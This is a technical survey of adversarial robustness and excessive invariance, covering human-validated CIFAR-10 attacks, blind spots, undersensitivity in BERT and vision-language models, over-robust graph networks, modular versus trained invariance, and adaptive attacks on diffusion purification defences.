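In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10 and hundreds of millions of artificial images in the same style. The network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, far above the figure of about 52% that *Robust Alignment* reported for a smaller network without extra data. AutoAttack still fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified those attacked images.

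The three people were correct about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was correct 44% of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have correctly classified the other 7,371 images, which gives an overall human accuracy of 90.5%. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

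That 39% amounts to about 280 images, or 3% of the test set. On these images, the attack apparently changed what the picture showed, and the network changed its prediction to match. The benchmark counts these predictions as errors, although they agree with people's answers. The study is therefore good evidence that a budget of 8/255 allows some semantic changes, but it doesn't show that the network ignores them. A direct test would be an attack that searches for images on which people change their answer but the network doesn't.

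The human figure of 90.5% is a rough estimate of the best score a classifier could reach while still agreeing with people. It may be too high, because AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might mislead them on more images. It may also be too low, because perhaps a third of the judges' errors came from pictures that were hard to recognise even before the attack. Their accuracy on the attacked images was only about 25% lower than on the unperturbed versions, so they must have misread more than a tenth of the unperturbed ones too. The panel was also small and unusual, with three judges from the research team.

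Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar limit without human judges. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. For artificial training images of perfect quality, this remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With current training methods, reaching the human level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

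The two limits can differ. An over-robust network could exceed the human limit by keeping the original label when people no longer see the original object, as the certified MNIST classifier did. A CIFAR-10 score well above 90% would be a reason to suspect excessive invariance. Adversarial training could encourage this. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create invalid images, which the network is then trained to classify under their original labels. They suggest leaving the 727 test images that AutoAttack made invalid out of the evaluation, which raises their network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

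### Blind spots

Balasubramanian and colleagues looked for failures in images changed by far more than the usual perturbation limit. They use "blind spot" for an image that looks like one thing but that the network confidently classifies as another, such as the terrier labelled "goose" described earlier.

Small steps at right angles to the gradient barely change confidence, but that alone doesn't explain why confidence can stay high along a long straight path. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that networks with ReLU activations divide the space of images into regions and are linear within each one. For an image with d values, a straight path through n regions typically has d − n directions at right angles to the gradient in all n regions. For an ImageNet photograph, even a path through a thousand regions therefore has nearly 150,000 such directions.

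The researchers started from about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and moved each towards five randomly chosen photographs of other classes. The table shows how different the final images looked from their targets, as measured by LPIPS, and the average confidence in the starting class along the straight path to the final image. The last column covers blends of the starting photograph with two final images, and gives the share on which confidence was at most 0.1 below its starting value.

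| Network | Visual difference from target | Confidence along the path | Blends that keep their confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.002 | 0.96 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.057 | 0.93 | 79% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.024 | 0.94 | 67% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.219 | 0.73 | 43% |

Blind spots exist in all four networks, so adversarial training doesn't create them. It increased the share of blends in ResNet-50 but not in DeiT-S, the same pattern as in the average confidences reported earlier. If the permitted drop in confidence is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the two DeiT-S networks are about equal, at 73% and 76%. In DeiT-S, adversarial training also left visible traces of the starting photograph in the final images. The researchers judged the images using LPIPS, other image measures and their own inspection, without a panel of people. This is probably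 adequate for the nearly perfect copies from the ordinary ResNet-50 but less so for the images from the robust DeiT-S.

Sensitivity and invariance are separate properties of a linear map, but Balasubramanian and colleagues explain how reducing one can increase the other. Suppose a map stretches changes in one direction tenfold and shrinks changes in another to a tenth. Dividing the whole map by ten removes the stretching in the first direction but shrinks changes in the second to a hundredth.

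### Pictures with an extra leg

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and they can fail to notice a change that people see immediately. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes tests on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs. The researchers asked five models whether the animal in each picture had four legs. Every model was right on all the original pictures, but average accuracy on the altered ones was 25%, half the accuracy of random guessing. In a separate test, removing the background improved counting accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the models had apparently been relying on the familiar scene.

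*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures excessive invariance on 197 pairs of images, one original and one edited, with the same question asked about both. Qwen-3B, a small open model, counted correctly on 138 of the original images. For 131 of those, it gave the same count after the edit, although the edit had changed the right answer. Rewording the question hardly helped, as the model still kept its old answer in 120 of 132 cases.

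Here the edit determines the correct label, so the test depends on the edit being clear. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that images with unambiguous edits are hard to make, possibly because image generators also tend to produce familiar versions of things. The researchers rejected unsuitable images and passed the unedited images through the same generator, so that a model couldn't identify an edited image by its style.

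The suspected cause in these cases is the models' reliance on what they learned about pumas, rather than robustness training. An extra leg is a nuisance change when the task is to name the animal but a semantic change when the task is to count its legs, so a model that learned mainly to name things could easily have learned to ignore it. A test for excessive invariance therefore needs to specify the question as well as the image.

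Some models instead score how well a caption matches an image. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes testing them for both errors at once, using 40,000 photographs with five captions each. It checks whether a reworded caption scores about the same as the original and whether a caption with a contradictory detail scores lower.

### Over-stability in reading comprehension

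Researchers who work on text call excessive invariance over-stability or undersensitivity. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a language model, to answer questions about short passages. One passage explains that the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, BERT gave the same answer with 99% confidence.

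Their attack searches for such questions automatically. It replaces a name with another of the same type, such as one country with another, or a word with another of the same part of speech. It makes up to six replacements in a question, trying up to 256 candidates at each step and keeping the five most promising questions. The attack succeeds if the model gives its original answer with higher confidence than before. The success rates therefore leave out many cases in which the model kept its answer without becoming more confident.

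At the largest search budget, replacing names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. Replacing other words succeeded on up to 95%, but many of the resulting questions made little sense. The researchers checked 100 successful attacks of each kind, counting an attack as valid if the new question was well formed and either needed a different answer or had none. They judged 84% of the name replacements and 51% of the word replacements valid. After this correction, both kinds of attack worked on a little under half of the questions.

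BERT had no robustness training, but its training data included thousands of unanswerable questions, which reduced its vulnerability without removing it. With a small search budget, name replacements succeeded on 34% of questions for BERT and on 70% for a model trained on an earlier dataset without unanswerable questions. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, was less vulnerable at the largest budget, where replacements succeeded on 34.5% of questions, but BERT failed on 90.7% of the questions on which RoBERTa failed. The weakness may therefore lie partly in the questions or the training data.

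One likely cause is that the training data often let a model ignore most of the question. If a passage contains only one number, a model can answer any "how many" question by finding it. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on such passages and tested it on passages with several numbers. Adding altered questions to the training data, labelled as having no answer, raised the model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 48.0 to 58.9.

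The same augmentation cut the rate of successful name attacks on the larger BERT from 54.7% to 18.9%, and it worked almost as well on names that had not appeared in training. Searching for the most damaging replacements during training worked less well, reducing the rate to 28.3%. Overall F1 stayed at about 76.5 in both cases. However, augmentation lowered BERT's exact-match accuracy on answerable questions from 70.1% to 66.1%, so part of the improvement may come from declining to answer more often.

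Augmentation also made BERT more robust to misleading sentences that are added to the passage but don't change the right answer. Its F1 on a test with these sentences rose from 66.0 to 70.3. Training a model to respond to the whole question can therefore reduce both kinds of error, at least for these two kinds of change.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Training against nuisance changes alone can have the opposite effect. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) compared two kinds of attack. One replaces words with synonyms, which should leave the label unchanged, and the other replaces one word with its antonym, which should change the label. Their tasks were MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP, in which it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

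They tested two defences against synonym attacks. A2T is adversarial training for text. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms during training and can certify that no allowed combination of synonyms changes the prediction. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model and task | Synonyms: ordinary | Synonyms: A2T | Synonyms: SAFER | Antonyms: ordinary | Antonyms: A2T | Antonyms: SAFER |
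|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| BERT, QQP | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% |

SAFER cut successful synonym attacks by two thirds or more, but made antonym attacks succeed 5 to 11 percentage points more often. It also increased successful antonym attacks on two other datasets. Accuracy on the original sentences changed little, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Each comparison uses the same model and task and changes only the training, which is good evidence that SAFER caused the added invariance.

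A2T, by contrast, left antonym attacks about as successful as before in three cases and made them less successful in the fourth. It also gave less protection against synonym attacks, so the trade-off may appear only when training enforces stability strongly. Consistent with this, smaller training batches made SAFER models more resistant to synonym attacks and more vulnerable to antonym attacks. The trade-off also depends on the type of semantic change. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

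No person checked the labels of the antonym examples. Chen and colleagues assumed that an antonym changes the correct answer and chose tasks where it usually should. They give an exception: replacing "great" with "bad" in a remark about the weather doesn't change the answer if the conclusion depends only on the second half of the sentence. The absolute success rates are therefore probably too high, but this overestimate affects all the training methods, so it's unlikely to explain the differences between them.

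The synonym lists may be part of the cause. SAFER treats words as synonyms if their numerical representations are close together, but such words are not always interchangeable. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" and "competition" mean different things in a sentence about the human race. Each mistaken synonym teaches the model to keep the same label when the meaning changes.

### Familiar problems with new answers

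Researchers have tested large language models for over-stability by changing well-known problems so that the familiar solution no longer works. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) contains 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Eleven leading models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently repeating the solution to the original puzzle. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) applies the same idea to 279 difficult mathematics problems. Every model did worse when a small edit made the original method fail. Many errors came from using the original method anyway, and showing a model the original problem with its solution could make this worse.

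Some of these errors may be reasonable misreadings. If a famous puzzle contains an odd detail, a person might also take it for a typo and answer the usual version. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tests this explanation on elementary school problems by telling the models that the text is correct and should be taken literally. The instruction helped somewhat, but most of the problem remained, so such misreadings explain only a small part of it. With the instruction, the models also generally did worse on the original problems.

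Language models also still make the opposite error, changing their answers when only the wording changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) strictly checks that each rewording keeps the question's meaning. Models frequently answered the original correctly and a rewording incorrectly, and in many cases did the reverse. A language model can thus be both too sensitive to wording and too insensitive to meaning. None of these tests compares models with and without robustness training, so they can't show whether such training contributes. The three tests with altered problems date from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the failure rates may now be lower.

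### Graphs with a known correct answer

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, and an attacker can try to change the prediction by adding or removing edges. People can't easily tell whether a node in a large graph still belongs to the same class after these changes. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty by using artificial graphs generated from known probabilities. These probabilities allow a Bayes classifier, which serves as the oracle, to calculate each node's most likely class before and after an attack.

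Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class are joined with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%, so a node has about four neighbours on average. Each neighbour therefore multiplies the odds that the node belongs to that neighbour's class by about 4.2. If a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, the odds based on its edges are 4.2², or about 18 to 1, for its own class. If an attacker adds three neighbours from the other class, the odds become 4.2 to 1 for that class. Unless the node's own features outweigh this, the three new edges change the correct label.

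The researchers varied how informative the features are, measured by K, the distance between the classes' average features relative to the noise. At K = 0.5, the best possible classifier is 59% accurate using features alone and 90% accurate when it also uses edges. At K = 5, it is 99% accurate using features alone. The table shows how many nodes' correct labels changed after the attacker added edges connecting them to the other class.

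| Edges added | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 38.2% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as the node already has | 60.0% | 49.1% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than that | 100% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Budgets of this size are common in research on graph attacks. A model that kept its prediction under every perturbation they allow would often be wrong. Gosch and colleagues use the term over-robustness for keeping a prediction after the correct label has changed, and they measure it as the share of a model's apparent robustness that lies beyond that change. For example, if a model keeps its prediction through four added edges but the correct label changes at the fourth, a quarter of its apparent robustness is over-robustness.

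All six types of graph neural network tested were over-robust when edges mattered, meaning they ignored some changes that should have altered their predictions. At K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's number of edges, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the apparent robustness of a graph convolutional network (GCN) under a weak attack. This attack joins a node to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. The share was 11.4% under Nettack, which chooses edges to mislead the model. The same networks also had ordinary adversarial examples, in which their predictions changed when they should have stayed the same.

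Robustness training can't be the cause, because these networks had none. A more likely explanation is that a graph neural network takes the features of a node's neighbours as input, but not their known labels. Adding a neighbour from the other class with similar features therefore hardly changes the network's input, although it is strong evidence about the node's class. Gosch and colleagues added label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges and combines them with the network's predictions. This lowered the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy, and often improved robustness to changes the network should ignore.

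They also extend Suggala's result for images to graphs, proving that a Bayes classifier minimises ordinary error, sensitivity errors and over-robustness together when it classifies a single new node. This proof also assumes a reference classifier, which is rarely available in real problems.

Real graphs have no such oracle, so the evidence from them is indirect. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers, the typical paper with a single link kept its predicted class through more than ten changes to its links. In the artificial graphs where edges mattered, a node's correct class changed, on average, after at most as many edge changes as the node had edges. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust. Adding label propagation made those predictions much less stable while keeping accuracy similar. But if the papers' text largely determines their subject,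 as features determine the class at K = 5, much of that stability could be correct.

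## Is it better to train invariance in or to remove perturbations with a separate module?

In a direct comparison from 2023, separate modules handled combinations of ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, better than trained invariance did, but using them required knowing which corruptions each image contained. Adversarial training has been more robust against attackers. Modules that clean an image before classification reduce accuracy on unperturbed images less than adversarial training does, and they also appeared more robust in early tests, but they have since lost much of that robustness under stronger attacks.

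### Undoing combinations of corruptions

Rain, fog and poor light can all affect the same photograph, and nobody could collect training images of every combination. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, therefore tested whether networks trained only on single corruptions could classify images with several at once. The six corruptions were a change in contrast, Gaussian blur, random pixel noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl.

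The training data contained clean images and copies with a single corruption. The test data contained 160 combinations, made up of all 30 ordered pairs, 40 ordered sets of three, and 30 each of four, five and six. Order matters because blurring a noisy image smears the noise, while adding noise to a blurred image leaves the noise sharp. Mason and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, on FaceScrub, and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes. They compared three methods:

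- Plain training minimises the classification loss on the clean and corrupted images together.
- Contrastive training adds the loss used in contrastive pretraining, with differently corrupted copies of one image as the pairs to pull together.
- The modular method starts with a network trained only on clean images, whose weights then stay fixed. Each corruption gets its own extra layer, which learns to turn the hidden features of a corrupted image into those of the clean one.

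At test time, an image that is both blurred and inverted passes through the blur module and the inversion module. To place each module, the researchers briefly trained a candidate between every pair of layers and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on held-out images with the same corruption.

Plain training, contrastive training and separate modules all classified images with a single corruption almost as well as an ordinary network classifies clean ones. Plain and contrastive training also stayed far above chance on pairs of corruptions, but accuracy fell with each added corruption and was rarely above chance for five or six. The contrastive loss improved only slightly on plain training, with the largest gains on CIFAR-10. The modules had the highest average accuracy in every group of corruption combinations on all three datasets, except for pairs on FaceScrub, where contrastive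 training was slightly ahead.

Despite the paper's title, the modules also learn a form of invariance, because they are trained with the same contrastive loss, which pulls each module's output towards the features of the clean image. However, each module handles one corruption and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, while contrastive training uses one set of weights to handle all six.

Mason and colleagues also tried removing the corruptions from the image itself. They trained one autoencoder (a network that takes in an image and outputs another) per corruption to restore the clean image, and chained the autoencoders together to handle combinations. These chains did relatively poorly on combinations of two or three corruptions, largely because the result depended on the order of the autoencoders. On larger combinations they often beat all the other methods, so hidden features are not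 always the best place to remove a corruption.

The modules have an unfair advantage in this comparison because their system received a list of the corruptions in each test image. Plain and contrastive training did not have this information, which may explain part of the modules' lead. In practice, a system processing camera images taken in the rain would first have to identify the corruptions. Every method except plain training also needs matching clean and corrupted copies of each image.

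The modular results varied more between training runs, mainly because the modules were placed differently. Placement hardly affects accuracy on single corruptions, so the selection step can't filter out bad placements. In a second run, the modules did much worse on FaceScrub but better on CIFAR-10 images with five corruptions. The paper's main results come from one of three runs, chosen as the most instructive.

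### Why invariance in training did not predict accuracy

To find out whether invariance mattered, Mason and colleagues measured how steadily each neuron in the last hidden layer responded to its preferred class. With activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

invariance = 1 − (highest activation − lowest activation)

over clean images and the relevant single corruptions. A second score compares the activation under a combination with the closest activation under one of its parts. In a worked example, a neuron's activation is 1.000 on clean images, 0.998 after a contrast change and 0.955 after blurring, for an invariance score of 0.955. After both changes together, its activation drops to 0.638. That is 0.317 below the closest single corruption, so the second score is only 0.683.

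On EMNIST, the first score had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations, while the second had a strong one. Results on the other datasets were mostly similar, although the first score did predict accuracy for plain training on CIFAR-10. Zaidi and colleagues found that more invariant networks recognised more transformed images from new categories, but they measured invariance to the same transformation they tested. The two studies suggest that invariance helps with the changes it covers but doesn't automatically extend to combinations of them.

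The contrastive loss also raised the first score only slightly. The researchers chose the weight of the loss by accuracy on the training corruptions, which may have favoured a weak penalty, so the experiment is a poor test of what much stronger invariance would do.

### Aligning features in robot control

Recent work on robots gives more favourable results for trained invariance. A world action model uses camera images and an instruction to predict both the upcoming video and the robot's next movements. A change in lighting shouldn't affect those movements. Ordinary augmentation trains the model on altered videos with the original movements as targets, but it doesn't compare the model's features for the original and altered versions.

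Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PICA-WAM*, add that comparison. A slowly updated copy of the model, the teacher, processes the original video, while the model in training processes the altered one. The added loss is

alignment loss = −cos( g(h(altered video)), h′(original video) )

Here h stands for features in the part of the model that generates movements, h′ for the teacher's features at a deeper layer, and g for a small network that the developers discard after training. The loss is lowest when the two sets of features point in the same direction.

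The table compares three versions of one model on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes the lighting, background, image noise, object layout or camera position. Sensitivity is the distance between the features of an original and an altered view, divided by the distance between the features of two moments in the same task. Deviation is the distance between the robot hand's final positions after it follows the movements predicted from each view. Both were measured on types of alteration that were absent from training.

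| Training | Success rate | Sensitivity of movement features | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos only | 69.6% | 0.486 | 16.4 mm |
| Augmentation | 79.0% | 0.189 | 11.2 mm |
| Augmentation and alignment | 83.1% | 0.075 | 6.2 mm |

Augmentation accounts for most of the improvement, and alignment adds 4.1 points. Only part of that 4.1-point gain comes from invariance to appearance. In a control experiment, the model learned from a teacher that received the same altered video, which alone raised the success rate to 81.3%. Pairing original and altered views therefore added the remaining 1.8 points.

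Zou and colleagues also replaced a few layers' video features from an original view with those from an altered view, and measured how much the predicted movement changed. In layers 21 to 25, the change was 84% as large in the model with augmentation as in the model without it, and 35% as large with alignment. Augmentation can thus leave a model internally sensitive to appearance, even if its success rate improves.

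Alignment helped much less in a model that was already robust. InternW0-Δ's success rate rose from 92.8% to 93.3% on the full benchmark but fell from 90.6% to 86.7% when the camera position changed. On a real robot, with a new tabletop and coloured lights, the method raised another model's success rate from 33.1% to 67.5% over 160 trials. That experiment didn't test augmentation alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from alignment.

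A model can also satisfy an alignment loss by discarding information. If its features no longer record where an object is, they will match across clean and noisy views. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk in models that plan by predicting how each possible movement would change their features. One version learned to make the same predictions from noisy images as from clean ones. Another had the same training plus an "anchor", a small network that must infer the robot's movement from the change in features.

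| Training | PushT, clean | PushT, noisy | Reacher, clean | Reacher, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.0% | 15.3% | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Alignment only | 91.6% | 31.3% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Alignment and anchor | 96.0% | 81.5% | 85.2% | 78.2% |

On PushT, a simulated pushing task, alignment alone lowered the success rate on clean images and recovered only a small part of the performance lost to noise. On Reacher, where the robot moves an arm to a target, alignment alone did slightly better under noise than the anchored version. The danger therefore depends on the task.

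These robot experiments don't contradict Mason and colleagues, because neither included separate modules for undoing changes, and LIBERO-Plus applies each kind of change on its own. Nobody appears to have compared such modules against this kind of alignment on the same combinations of changes.

### How denoisers work against attackers

Perturbations are harder for a denoising module to remove when an attacker designs them with the module in mind. Some designs, such as feature denoising, work inside the classifier. Feature denoising adds layers that smooth the hidden feature maps, for example by averaging each position with similar ones, because a perturbation too faint to notice in the pixels can grow into strong noise several layers later. Developers normally combine these layers with adversarial training, so feature denoising isn't a full alternative to it.

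Other denoisers clean the image before the classifier receives it. They can be trained to minimise the pixel difference between the cleaned image and the unperturbed original, but the small errors that remain can still grow inside the classifier. A classifier-guided denoiser avoids this by training on the difference between the classifier's features or outputs for the two images. This focuses training on the errors that affect that classifier, but it also makes the denoiser specific to it.

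Diffusion purification needs no adversarial examples at all. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The purifier first mixes the input x with fresh noise,

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot. It then runs the diffusion model from that point back to a clean image, which goes to an ordinary classifier. The hope is that the noise drowns the attacker's faint pattern while the larger shapes survive, and that the diffusion model rebuilds a natural picture around them.

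In *DiffAttack* (2023), a moderate amount of noise gave the best robust accuracy. According to the paper, more noise makes the reconstruction less accurate and so lowers accuracy on clean images, while a short process with little noise makes it easier to compute the gradients for an attack.

### First claims and adaptive attacks

DiffPure, the purifier that made this approach popular, dates from 2022. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025), its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

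The attack, however, used approximate gradients. An attacker who wants exact ones must trace the effect of each pixel through every denoising step and then through the classifier, and storing all those calculations takes more memory than a graphics card has. *ADBM* (2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) both solve this by saving only the intermediate images and recalculating each step when its gradient is needed. In Du and colleagues' tests, memory use stayed constant however many steps the purifier took, and running time doubled. Because the purifier is random, their attack also averages the gradient over 20 purifications at each step of the attack.

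The table compares these evaluations with the best adversarially trained network from *Robust Alignment*. That network has the same architecture (WideResNet-28-10) as the classifier in Du and colleagues' tests. All the results use CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial training scores much higher than this with a larger network and extra training data.

| Defence and evaluation | Original images | Under attack |
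|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, developers' evaluation | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| DiffPure, *ADBM* | 90.5% | 45.8% |
| DiffPure, Du and colleagues, one purification | 89.0% | 45.7% |
| DiffPure, Du and colleagues, average of 50 purifications | 93.3% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 82.8% | 52.1% |

The purifier's 18-point lead over this adversarially trained network became a deficit of about 9 points, but it kept its advantage on original images. Du and colleagues used 510 test images, so their 42.8% has a margin of error of about four points. The small differences between the three later estimates may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between them and the first claim is much too large to be.

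The same defence appears even more accurate, at 86.1%, if the attacker uses a cruder approximation and computes gradients as though the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation works against simpler defences, such as JPEG compression and blurring filters, because their output stays close to the original image. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the approximation is less accurate for them.

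Other purifiers lost more robust accuracy. One takes 1,500 small random steps towards images to which an energy-based model (another kind of generative model) assigns high probability. Its reported robust accuracy was 54.9%, but Du and colleagues measured 6.1% after retraining the energy-based model with a smoother activation function so that exact gradients would exist.

On ImageNet, an attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier from the reported 40.9% to 22%. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 26.4% and 35.5% at the same budget, depending on the activation function. The attack was tested on only 100 images, so the gap between 22% and 26.4% could be due to chance.

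Researchers continue to propose stronger purifiers, but some of their tests still rely on approximations. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a purifier without exploitable randomness and reports better robustness than earlier ones, but its main adaptive attack uses approximate gradients. *NADD* (2026) follows an evaluation method that computes gradients through a shortened purification with fewer, longer steps. Both results may be right, but after DiffPure it seems reasonable to ask for an exact-gradient attack before ranking a purifier above adversarial training.

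### How much of the robustness is randomness?

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, although the natural explanation for purification is that it moves them closer. The average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. A standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

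They attribute the robustness to two other causes, compression and randomness. When they fixed the purifier's random numbers, purification shrank the radius of a set of slightly different inputs from about 1.00 to 0.24, which weakens the attacker's perturbation. When the random numbers were free to vary, they affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between the inputs did. The attacker then has to find one perturbation that works for many unpredictable outputs, and the gradient for one set of random numbers is a poor guide for another set.

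To separate the two causes, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) proposes attacks where the attacker knows the random numbers in advance. Liu and Wei cite a robust accuracy of 16.8% under such an attack. The adversarially trained network uses no randomness, so its 52.1% already allows for an attacker with full knowledge.

Even if real attackers can't predict a purifier's random numbers, many of them can try again. If a purifier fails on an image 10% of the time, an attacker who submits that image ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, object that earlier evaluations classified each attacked image only once. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, point out that spam and phishing filters often don't limit retries. When they counted an attack as successful if any of several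 purifications led to an error, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

Kassis and colleagues also argue that the diffusion model used for purification is itself a neural network with weaknesses, rather than a fixed filter that an attacker must get past. They prove that an ordinary gradient attack through the whole system steers the denoising steps so that the purifier produces images the classifier gets wrong.

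They suggest purifying several copies and taking a majority vote, which restores part of the robustness against perturbations within a norm ball. They then defeat the vote with smooth changes that shift neighbouring pixels together and look more like natural variation than static does. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard purifiers drop to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under this attack, and reports that its own purifier remains substantially more robust. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than any norm of the change, so the 0.0% isn't comparable with the 52.1% for adversarial training. A fair comparison would require running the same attack on both kinds of defence.

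### Certificates from denoised smoothing

Randomness can also provide a guarantee. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, then no perturbation of ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.64, and 99% guarantees 1.16. The proof works because a small shift of the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the vote can't change much either.

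Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so randomized smoothing used to require training a classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead places a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The robustness guarantee still holds, because the proof applies to the denoiser and classifier as a single function and makes no assumption about how either works. The certificates were almost as good as those of noise-trained classifiers when the denoiser was trained with full access to the classifier, but not when it was trained with only query access.

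*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure, the noise level and the diffusion model's setting have to match, so that

σ² = (1 − α) / α

For σ = 0.5, this gives α = 0.8. The 2022 paper obtained better certificates than any earlier defence for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, without training anything new. The method depends on the denoised images looking like the classifier's training data, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) tries to correct the remaining mismatch.

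A better attack can't break these certificates, but they cover smaller perturbations than the earlier tests allowed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each one by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A guarantee up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 covers such uniform changes only up to about 2.3/255. Kassis and colleagues add that certifying an image takes thousands of noisy copies of it, which rules the method out for many uses.

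### Cost and accuracy on clean images

Adversarial training requires extra computation only once, when a developer trains the new classifier, which then labels each image in a single pass. A diffusion purifier leaves the classifier unchanged, which suits a developer who can't retrain the model or wants one defence for several models. But every image must then pass through the diffusion model, often more than once.

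Purification can use far fewer steps than the original designs. In *ADBM*'s tests, 100 random denoising steps gave 90.5% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack, while a single step of a deterministic version gave 91.8% and 41.4%.

A purifier also needs a diffusion model trained on suitable images. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food, robust accuracy was 7.7%, compared with 35.5% for a similar model trained on CIFAR-10. A model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images did as well as the CIFAR-10 model, with 37.9% robust accuracy.

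All these figures are less certain because the evaluations take so much compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) spent about 2,000 GPU hours on one attack against a diffusion purifier and stopped there. A separate attack on a weakened version, with only nine denoising steps, reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, but it started from just 64 correctly classified images. Adversarially trained networks take little enough compute to test on thousands of images.

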